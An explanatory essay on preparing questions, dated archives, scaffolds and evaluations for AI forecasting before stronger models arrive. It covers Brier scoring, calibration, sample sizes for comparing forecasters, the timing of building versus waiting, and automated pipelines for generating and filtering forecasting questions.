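# Preparing Scaffolds, Datasets and Evaluations for AI Forecasting and Analysis Before Stronger Models Arrive

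## What latent epistemic capability is, and what can be prepared for it

AI forecasting is the use of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely future events are. It is part of a wider field, sometimes called AI for epistemics, that uses these models to find out what is true, weigh arguments and advise on decisions. Developers release stronger models every few months, but it takes much longer to put together what people need before they can rely on a model's advice, such as a set of questions with known answers or a searchable archive of dated sources. One response is to prepare these resources in advance, so that people can use each new model on important questions soon after its release.

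An official may have three weeks to advise a minister on a proposed rule in the month after a much stronger model comes out. The official can ask the model and will get a fluent answer, probably with a percentage in it, but won't know how often events happen when this model gives them a 70% chance, whether it does better with a search tool, or what it tends to get wrong about legislation. Finding out requires test questions with known answers, and three weeks is too short to collect them. A laboratory deciding whether to release a system is in much the same position.

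Speed and price are no longer the main obstacle. Hiring a team of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). In an earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% probability after five minutes, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody can check the answer before 2040.

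### Capability, latent capability and scaffolds

Epistemic capability is a model's ability to find out what is true, forecast, weigh arguments and advise. Part of this ability is latent, meaning that it does not show in ordinary use but could with suitable prompts, tools, data or training.

In *Project ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden separated work that raises a model's latent capabilities from work that makes people better at drawing them out, and preferred the second kind for safety reasons. A model with bad aims could use abilities that its developers have never managed to use, so it is dangerous for a model to have many unused abilities. Drawing them out shows developers what the model can do and lets them use those abilities. Finnveden gave an example in a later essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). A developer who trains a model to predict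 the stock market may end up with a system full of powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but see only the projected prices.

The usual way to draw out a model's latent ability is a scaffold, software that gives the model search, tools, steps to follow and ways of combining several answers. The startup Cassi AI uses a typical one, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). A model writes sub-questions and search queries, and the software retrieves current documents and filters them for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a more structured scaffold, which starts from a forecasting model of the event, gathers the inputs that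 model requires, derives a base probability and then adjusts it factor by factor for the particular circumstances. It was more accurate than research agents that cost considerably more to run. It also produces a report showing what changed the probability, which may matter as much as accuracy to an official who has to defend a recommendation.

A capable model may fail to be useful in other ways. The minister probably needs a conditional forecast of what will happen to prices or accidents if the government adopts the rule. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. In Alexander's example, a bad economy brings a party to power and then continues, so "if this party wins, the economy will be bad" is true even though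 the party didn't cause the bad economy. A model may also give an excellent answer too late for the decision, or to somebody who has no reason to trust it.

### The life of one question

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a stated deadline and rules for deciding the answer. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides an example. Its obligations for many "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the spring and early summer of that year, EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement to postpone them, and anyone with a product to certify wanted to know whether the postponement would become law.

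"Will the EU delay the AI Act?" is unusable as a forecasting question because it has no deadline, it doesn't specify which obligations count, and somebody could argue that the provisional agreement had already settled it. A usable version would be "Will the EU's Official Journal publish, before 2 December 2026, a regulation that postpones the AI Act's obligations for the high-risk systems in Annex III?" Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. The answer depends on what the Official Journal publishes rather than on press reports. The deadline is 2 December because, under the agreement, providers whose systems were already on the market would have to mark AI-generated content from that date, so the text had to be law by then to work as planned.

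The next step is to gather evidence. The law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives exact new dates, down to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, which suggests that the negotiators had little left to settle. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that points the other way. When a large institution had announced an intention and the question was whether it would follow through within three months, the answer was almost always no, and EU deadlines were among the examples. But a provisional agreement is much further along than an announcement, and this question allows about five months. Suppose a forecaster weighs all this and says 80%.

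Resolution means deciding, after the deadline, what the answer was. The answer here is yes, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the Annex III date to 2 December 2027. If the regulation had postponed only some of the Annex III obligations, the wording above would not have settled the answer, and the organiser might have had to annul (cancel) the question.

The forecast then gets a score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

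$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The score for this one question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the postponement had failed, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the error is squared, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Hedging at 60% raises the expected score to 0.20, and exaggerating to 95% raises it to about 0.18.

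### Calibration and the trouble with single results

The score of 0.04 is very weak evidence that the forecaster was any good. A forecast of 95% would have scored better, at 0.0025, even though 80% may have been closer to the real chance. As Bosse and colleagues note, the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, and we observe only one draw from it.

The US Senate elections of November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, in 16 races. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The Democrat won, but one race is too little evidence to conclude much, and 16 are still too few. Alaska was undecided, so Good Judgment calculated the average scores for both possible results,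 where lower is better: 0.086 for the superforecasters against 0.101 for the market if the Democrat won there, and 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican did. The superforecasters were ahead either way, but that single race could change either average by a quarter or more.

Telling two similar forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 on each event that happens and worse by 0.13 on each that does not, an average advantage of only 0.01 per question. With about 320 independent questions, a test at the usual threshold of statistical significance would detect that advantage only about half the time. Questions on related events provide less information, because forecasts on them tend to be right or wrong together.

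Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Crowds can be well calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, found market probabilities highly calibrated, although EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

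Calibration alone is not skill. Bosse and colleagues built a set of 1,499 questions, of which about 29% resolved yes. Someone who answered "29%" to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated, would score about 0.207, and would be of no help to anybody. To separate the two things the paper sorts forecasts into ten bins by probability and splits the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

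Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and the share of those events that happened. Refinement measures how much that share varies between bins, so it is higher for forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty, about 0.207 here, depends only on the overall share of yes answers and is the same for every forecaster. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set, with a calibration error of 0.013 and refinement of 0.085.

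The same paper contains a small, direct measurement of latent capability. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro forecast once from ordinary research and once with three to five researched sub-questions added. The added research improved its score from 0.141 to 0.132. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, meaning the probabilities matched events more closely, but refinement, the model's ability to tell which events would happen, slipped slightly from 0.091 to 0.083. The overall improvement held in 94.4% of statistical resamplings, which is suggestive rather than firm. The sub-question research also took place two days after the main research, so it could have picked up fresher news.

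### What can be prepared

Finnveden's January 2024 list already contained most of the idea. It proposed repeated tests of training and scaffolding methods on held-out questions, called for datasets, and suggested that simply publishing evaluations of existing models might give laboratories a reason to improve them. Finnveden considered the work urgent because good advice might otherwise arrive after the problems it was meant to help with. The August essay groups measuring epistemic capability with advancing it. Finnveden argued that a good benchmark can inspire people to improve models for a long time and also shows governments and AI companies what the models can do. Finnveden wanted such work to be the kind that more computing power would not make redundant and that industry was not about to do anyway.

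One forerunner the essay lists is notes by Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, on epistemic processes in which language models do most of the work. Forecasting is only one component of such a process. Other components collect data, write and resolve questions, and present the results, and people can build and test many of these separately.

The assets that make up the strategy are these:

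| Asset | What it does for a later model |
|---|---|
| Forecasting questions | They give the model precise things to answer from its first day, in areas where decisions are pending. |
| Resolved outcomes | They let people score or train the model without waiting for new events. |
| Dated archives | They let the model forecast past events from what people could read at the time. |
| Scores of earlier models and of people | They show whether the new model is an improvement, and on what. |
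| Scaffolds | They supply search, tools and working steps that engineers can adapt. |
| Failure records | They show testers where to look first for errors. |
| Expert reasoning | It provides worked examples for questions that no outcome will settle. |
| Links to decisions | They bring the model's answers to someone who can act on them in time. |

Bosse and colleagues had prepared several of these before Gemini 3 Pro came out. They wrote their questions in early autumn 2025 and stored the research for each one in late October. The new model therefore needed only a single call per question to produce its forecasts, and it beat GPT-5 working from the same research (0.134 to 0.149, where lower is better). The outcomes still took time, because the questions ran until 31 December, and a stronger model could not have shortened that wait.

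A record of forecasts can also be an asset even if nobody designed it as a benchmark. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists expert, public and AI probabilities side by side, with the reasons three AI systems gave. It still shows resolved and annulled questions, so later readers can see the failures too.

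As of December 2026, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with top humans on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems by only about six months, so a scaffold whose only advantage is accuracy may not stay useful for long.

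## Choosing what to build before stronger models arrive

A small team cannot build all of these assets at once, and a better model may soon be able to produce some of them in an afternoon. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, considers what to prioritise. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, published it in April 2026. The title refers to using AI to build AI tools for epistemics.

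### How the bottleneck moves

Around 2024, model quality was the main limit on these tools. By April 2026, Forethought thought that existing models could run many useful tools, which were missing mainly because nobody had done the development work. That obstacle is shrinking too, since AI does a growing share of programming and research. An organisation with enough money will increasingly be able to buy development work by paying for computing power (compute). Compute itself stays scarce, as do people's trust and ground truth, meaning independently established right answers for scoring outputs.

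Developers have to buy compute to run AI workers and their experiments, and perhaps to train specialised models, so the best tools may come from whoever has the most money. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building rival ones. Another problem is that people rely on the tools they already know and trust, so a mediocre early tool can stay in use after better ones appear.

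Ground truth matters most when the goal is an excellent tool rather than a useful one. Coding agents became good partly because developers can test whether a program works. Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but nobody has a comparable test for strategic advice. Developers can use human judgement instead, but it takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up the other work. Suppose a project takes 80 days of engineering and 20 days of expert grading. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them for grading. Speeding up the engineering further could save at most eight more days.

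The scarce input differs between applications. Forethought regards forecasting as a fairly easy case because outcomes supply the ground truth, investors are probably already interested, and a good public record will persuade users. The most useful preparation may be data infrastructure, such as models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which researchers could test on later events. The main worry about misinformation trackers is that people will come to trust a bad one. Ground truth is hard to get for conceptual research because people are poor at judging, at the time, whether an argument has clarified something or merely satisfied them.

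Forethought argues about where this shift is heading but doesn't measure how far it has gone. The claim about compute is the hardest to judge, because nobody yet knows how much compute automated research on these tools will need.

### Preparing data at human speed

Forethought proposes three strategies for data:

- **Collect it now.** Somebody who expects to need many human judgements about what wise decisions look like can go out and gather them.
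- **Set up continuing collection.** A research group can record its internal discussions, so that AI can later learn to do that kind of research.
- **Design automated creation.** One possibility is a self-play loop, in which a model generates its own training signal by practising against itself. The designer needs good reason to expect the practice to make the model more accurate and not just more persuasive.

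Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden especially favour starting on collection and recording now because people do this work at human speed. Collecting a week of a research group's discussions takes a week, and more AI labour may not shorten that by much. Nobody can go back and record last year's discussions. A self-play loop runs at machine speed, but designing one early could still be worthwhile because a model might learn a great deal from the right loop before it could invent that loop itself.

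Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, also from 2026, suggests that preparation could bring automated macrostrategy forward by three to six months. Automated macrostrategy means AI that does big-picture research on questions such as what rights digital beings should have or which emerging technologies are dangerous. Having it a few months earlier might matter a great deal if AI is changing the world quickly at the time.

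The estimate is a judgement with no model or calculation behind it. It rests on a list of things that might help:

- training data and tests
- scaffolds
- a better system than journals and peer review for AI researchers to build on each other's work
- human managers who know how to use the newest models
- willingness to spend far more than $100 million on running those models

Forethought does not say how many months each would contribute. This matters to anyone building datasets, because most of the gain could come from the money. Forethought also says it is unsure of the technical details. It points to a dataset of rated conceptual arguments by Oesterheld and colleagues, and thinks training would probably require dozens of times more human ratings.

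Alexander estimates that general models trail specialised forecasting systems by about six months, which suggests that a lead of this size is possible where forecasts can be scored against outcomes. This is a rough guide to strategy, where the lead could be smaller because builders can't easily tell whether a change has helped, or larger because the companies that make general models face the same difficulty.

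### Whether to wait instead

Later models may do all of this faster and better, which would make the early work a waste. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe two ways this could happen. Automation may make the work trivially easy to repeat, or a change of technology may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought predicted that much of the work that improves epistemic capabilities in the short run would stop mattering after a couple of years. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, says in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* that he should have delayed at least two major projects.

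A half-joking paper by astronomers helps to show when this objection applies. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when it is better to postpone a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months (Moore's law). A group that waits and buys a faster machine can then finish before a group that starts at once, but only if the job is long enough. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts immediately. A job of about 41 months finishes roughly three months sooner if the group waits a year before starting.

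The same reasoning applies to preparing assets for AI, although the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a job takes *T* months at today's speed and that the speed of such work doubles every *d* months. A team that waits *w* months, and then works at the speed available on that day, finishes at

$$F(w) = w + T \cdot 2^{-w/d}$$

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the job by less and less. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

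$$w^{*} = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T \ln 2}{d}\right)$$

This is positive only if *T* ln 2 is greater than *d*, so waiting pays only for jobs longer than about 1.44 doubling times.

| Job at today's speed (months) | Speed doubles every (months) | Best wait (months) | Finish after best wait (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.8 | 11.5 |
| 24 | 6 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

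If a project would take a year starting now and the doubling time is six months, waiting for the best time to start finishes it only about two weeks sooner. Waiting saves much more time if the project is longer or progress is faster.

Nobody has measured the right value of *d*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training algorithms improve about threefold a year and that hardware performance for a given price improves about 1.35-fold, which together imply that the efficiency of training models doubles roughly every six months. But that may have little to do with how fast a team can write and check questions.

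*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, cites an earlier finding that the length of task the best models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That length is the time a human expert needs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so it measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how quickly the model works. Any such trend may also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which gives scientists a similar formula for deciding when not to compute, cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

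Comparing only finishing dates understates the appeal of waiting, because waiting can also save work. With a six-month doubling time, a team that waits six months before starting the 12-month job still finishes in month 12 but does only half the work. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the related point that people can work on other things when they can realistically wait and have a job done with little effort later.

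However, the formula assumes that a team keeps the speed it starts with, as an astronomer does after buying a computer. A team that prepares data can switch to each new model as it comes out. If speed rises continuously and all the finished work stays usable, the 12-month job takes *d* log₂(1 + *T* ln 2/*d*), or about 7.5 months, when the team starts immediately. Waiting 2.8 months first would delay the finish to about month 8.8. Under these assumptions, starting immediately always gives the earliest finish.

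The ability to upgrade also makes a large difference in AI training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculated how long developers should train a model before a deadline, given improving hardware and growing budgets. The best length was about nine months if they had to keep their original hardware, and 3.6 years if they could add better hardware as money came in. It fell to about ten months when a later addition to the analysis included improving algorithms, which developers can't easily change during a run. For a team preparing assets, the equivalent question is whether finished work will still be useful with a new model. Resolved forecasting questions usually will be, though prompts tuned to one model's behavior may stop working well.

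Delaying work until a stronger model arrives doesn't help when the work has to wait for real-world events. Suppose a 12-month job consists of three months of drafting questions and nine months of waiting for the events. A stronger model speeds up only the drafting, so a team that delays by 2.8 months finishes around month 14 instead of month 12. Testing a model can also take longer than the computing requires. METR needs about 1,000 runs for a time-horizon evaluation, which in theory take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious results.

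Another reason for caution about building these tools early is that they could speed up AI development. In a comment on a forum copy of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a reader argued that a model with generally better epistemic capabilities will also be better at research, including research that advances AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh any such acceleration against the benefit of having the tool sooner. Data that trains models to reason better in general would probably speed up AI development more than a public record of forecasts would.

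### Three questions to ask of any asset

Anyone deciding whether to build something now can ask:

1. Can later AI labour compress the time it takes?
2. How fast does it lose value when models change?
3. What would it cost to recreate?

A prompt chain is a fixed series of instructions in which each answer feeds into the next. For a forecast, the instructions might be to find how often similar events have happened, list reasons why this case is different, and then give a probability. A later model could write and test a chain like this quickly. The chain is also likely to become less useful as models improve, even if it brings a measurable gain today. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden imagined future forecasters that would use past frequencies flexibly, as human forecasters do, without hard-coded steps. Recreating the chain might take a few days if the team had kept its test questions.

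Forethought argues that a scaffold the next generation of models will make obsolete may still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or speeds up the production of useful data. An official with a decision due in three weeks, for example, should use whatever works now. Building up a collection of prompt chains for models that don't exist yet makes much less sense.

A year of live forecasts, recorded before the events and stored with their outcomes, is a much better candidate for early work. AI labour can speed up writing questions, forecasting and resolving, and a team could collect thousands of one-month forecasts in a month. But the team can't score a twelve-month forecast in less than twelve months, or learn how a system performs in a financial crisis during a month without one.

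The record remains evidence of how well a particular system forecast, although people will care less about it once they stop using that system. Its questions eventually stop being a useful test for new models, because a model may have learned the answers in training if the questions resolved before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* says these cutoffs are typically 6 to 12 months in the past. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes this problem with a set of 299 questions from early 2025, which now predates most leading models' cutoffs.

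A team cannot recreate a live record afterwards. The nearest substitute is backtesting, or testing a forecaster on past events with the outcomes hidden, which requires web pages as they stood at the time. FutureSearch captures 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question at the time of the forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes backtesting as useful but error-prone, does not accept it as conclusive evidence that a bot matches a superforecaster, and recommends further testing in live tournaments. A team that can build only one of these two assets should therefore start the live record, save the source pages as it goes, and add new questions as the old ones expire. It can write the prompt chain in the week a new model comes out.

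## Generating forecasting questions automatically

A team that keeps adding new questions may need a thousand or more to tell two good forecasters apart. Writing them by hand is slow, and even careful writers make mistakes. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Several research groups have therefore automated the writing.

### How many questions a test needs

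Suppose two forecasters answer the same *n* questions. On each one, a tester subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's. If these paired differences have an average of δ and a standard deviation of σ, a test at the 5% significance level has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) when

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

A realistic value for δ is 0.009, which is how much Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* when both models had the same research notes and prompt. Assuming σ is 0.10, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.000081, or about 970 questions.

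Published results give a rough check on that assumption. The Gemini comparison covered 1,417 questions and had a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.016, which implies a σ of about 0.13. At that value, the tester needs around 1,700 questions to detect a difference of 0.009. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports a lead of 0.010 ± 0.003 for the company's own system on 1,810 questions. That implies a σ of about 0.065, at which the tester needs only around 400 questions.

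Whether a gap between two forecasters is statistically significant depends a lot on how similar they are. On a newer set of 2,386 questions, FutureSearch found that a gap of 0.005 between its own system and Claude Opus 5 was significant, but a gap of the same size between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol was not. FutureSearch's system combines several sets of forecasts, including some from Opus 5, so the two probably tend to be right and wrong on the same questions.

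The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same situation, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 1,750. Even with independent questions, detecting very small differences takes too many questions to be practical. FutureSearch measured a difference of only 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and detecting that reliably with σ at 0.10 would take more than 300,000 questions.

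### From seed text to finished question

Bosse and colleagues built their pipeline at FutureSearch. They ran it between 27 September and 2 October 2025, asking it for questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December.

The pipeline starts from a seed, a piece of text that supplies a subject. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves or produce topics too broad for a precise question. Of the 2,500 seeds the team used, 1,800 were articles found through GDELT, a project that catalogues world news, and 200 came from Media Cloud, a similar project. The other 500 were written explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.

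For each seed, an agent (a model that can search the web and choose its own next steps) does some research and proposes up to seven draft questions. It is instructed to write questions on which a good forecast would lie between 5% and 95%, and on which two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points. Another agent then turns each draft into a full question with background, definitions and rules for deciding the answer. It can also move a numerical threshold to the point where the outcome is most uncertain. For example, by autumn 2025 the United States had already recorded 100 measles cases that year, so a question with that threshold would have been pointless. The question in the finished set uses a threshold of about 2,000 cases.

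Four more agents check every question:

1. One grades whether more research and better judgement should lead to a better forecast. Only the top grade, "great", passes.
2. One grades whether the question is free of ambiguity, with the same pass mark.
3. One judges whether an AI agent will be able to find the answer later, and has to be more than 95% sure.
4. One makes a quick forecast, to catch answers that are nearly certain. The team had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but found so few that it kept them.

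The last step removes duplicates. Software converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups questions whose embeddings are close together. A small model then looks for true duplicates in each group.

The 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 candidate questions, of which 1,499 were kept, a little more than one in ten. Discarding most candidates is deliberate, because models are better at recognising a good question than at writing one. If every candidate went through all four checks, the process took about 49 agent runs for each question kept. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says this is expensive but costs far less than forecasting the same questions at expert level.

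Regulation and policy make up 22.5% of the set, US government 12.6%, economics and markets 11.7%, international security 11.2% and court cases 10.0%. The rest includes diplomacy over the Gaza war (8.1%), extreme weather (5.6%), Iran's nuclear programme (4.1%) and space launches (3.9%).

Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. All of these questions had already received top marks from the automatic checks, so those checks are more lenient than an experienced person. When FutureSearch reused the set for its next benchmark, it removed another 82 questions, partly because some had unclear rules or answers that people could have known in advance. Anyone running a similar pipeline should plan for human review of at least a sample.

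### Templates over data series

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark, fills much of its question bank by using a fixed template to turn data series into questions, without any research agents (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's figure by a given date. Software can substitute another country or date, and later reads the answer from the same data. Each question has eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years away.

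The original bank held 4,375 template questions and 2,060 questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The designers also paired questions and asked for the chance that both events would happen, that only one would, and so on, which made more than six million pairs available. But the pairs contain no new events, so they do little to solve the sample-size problem. Of the 4,375 template questions, 3,220 used ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, so the designers drew equal numbers of questions from each source for every test.

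Bosse and colleagues criticise questions generated from templates and recurring data as highly correlated or relatively trivial. That seems fair for a benchmark meant to resemble policy decisions, because much of the work in answering a template question is finding how often a data series has moved by the amount asked about before. That is still a useful skill to test, and template questions take almost no effort to produce.

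### Questions written from news articles

Even a thousand questions is a small number for training a model, and waiting for the answers can take months. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* by generating questions from news articles that already contained the answers. They collected 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN and the *Irish Times*. DeepSeek v3 wrote three questions from each article, in the future tense and with short answers such as a name or a place. One question from a later batch is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

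They preferred short-answer questions to yes-or-no questions because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, and training then rewards bad reasoning. In their experiments, though, a model trained only on short-answer questions did not improve on yes-or-no ones, so they included both in the final training mix.

The filtering was severe:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 744,963 |
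| Article clearly supports the answer, and question looks forward | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Wording no longer gives away the answer | 150,500 |
| No numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Event resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The surviving 7% make up a dataset called OpenForesight. The most instructive stage dealt with questions that contained their own answers. More than 40% of the questions selected up to that point did, although the instructions forbade it. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and an exact text search caught the rest.

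Chandak and colleagues found that training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. Training on the same number of questions whose wording didn't give away the answer made it better, and training on just 10,000 questions from the full filtering process improved it more. A builder with a limited budget for training questions should probably spend more of it on filtering and less on generating questions.

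After training on all 52,183 questions and some from Metaculus, a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) became competitive with much larger ones. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also trained a model on real-world outcomes. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

Writing questions backwards creates a problem that no text search can remove. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, point out that the events in such question sets are chosen after the fact. For example, an article about Ukraine's new prime minister exists because parliament appointed one. A forecaster asked who the new prime minister will be by 17 July can therefore infer that someone will be appointed by then, which people could not have been sure of a month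 earlier. Bosse and colleagues also used news articles, but only for inspiration, and their agents wrote questions about events that had not yet happened.

The three methods compare roughly as follows:

| | Web-research agents | Templates over data | Dated news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | High: about 49 agent runs | Almost nothing | Low: several model calls |
| Variety | Wide within current affairs | Limited to what the data measure | Wide, but limited to events that newspapers reported |
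| Difficulty | Writers can aim for uncertain outcomes | Often a matter of trends and past frequencies | Uneven, and easier where the news came late |
| Use for training | Good, after months of waiting | Quick for any past date, but narrow | Tens of thousands of questions at once |

A team that wants to know how a model will perform on pending policy decisions should pay for research agents to write its questions. Templates are a good supplement, especially for long horizons, where writing a new set of careful questions every two weeks is impractical.

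### How generation goes wrong

The most embarrassing failure is generating a question whose answer is already settled. In early experiments without web search, Bosse and colleagues' models generated a question about whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

Other cases are harder to spot. For *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) generated a question about which country's measles status the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside that of the United States in April 2026. The organisation had already named Mexico in January, and GPT-5.5, with web search, concluded that public evidence had pointed to Mexico the previous November. They discarded the question and now have a model look for the earliest date on which somebody could have worked out each answer. Other builders could easily copy this check.

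Models also invent sources, and web research reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When an expert checked 100 of the 1,499 questions, two depended on sources that did not publish the necessary data.

Some questions have near-certain answers partly because the writer misjudges how likely the outcomes are. Bosse and colleagues' question-writing agents aimed for outcomes with a 30% to 70% chance, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. The models that later forecast these questions gave an average probability of 37% to 42%. Both the writers and the forecasters seem to have overestimated how much would happen in three months, especially where a large institution had announced a plan. A builder could use the results of one batch to correct the thresholds in the next.

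Filtering out easy questions can go too far. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could answer confidently from old articles, which left 330. None of the four best models ranked the right answer first on 229 of these, and all four did on 33. The models therefore differed in accuracy on only 68 questions, although the probabilities they gave on the others still provide some information.

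A question set can pass a duplicate check and still cover the same topics repeatedly. Bosse and colleagues had a model compare 180 pairs of questions, each pair from the same topic, and it found no duplicates and only 2% that were quite similar. Yet their set includes separate questions on whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season will have at least four major hurricanes, whether its total storm energy will reach a certain level, and whether the US weather agency will call it above normal. A busy season makes a yes more likely on all three. Hurricanes and other extreme weather, Gaza, Iran's nuclear programme and one climate summit together account for about a fifth of the set, so its 1,499 questions provide less evidence than 1,499 independent ones would.

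Finally, questions generated from news mostly cover the topics that news outlets cover. All of the *FutureSim* questions came from Al Jazeera articles, and 74% concern international politics, war or sport. Technology, business, health and science fall under "other", a category that makes up about 8% of the questions and includes several more subjects. The choice of sources is also limited, because Reuters, the Associated Press and many other outlets do not let the public web archives that these projects use copy their articles.

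The obvious remedy is to change the seeds. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) presents a 13-stage pipeline that starts from research papers and ranks candidate questions by importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency. For someone interested in biosecurity or AI, research papers should be much better seeds than a general news feed, though they have their own biases and often concern developments that will take years to resolve.

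### Whether stronger models score better

Bosse and colleagues tested their question set by checking that more capable models did better on it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 (lower is better), ahead of GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini at 0.155. Among Google's older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.165 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 statistical resamplings of the questions, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of them.

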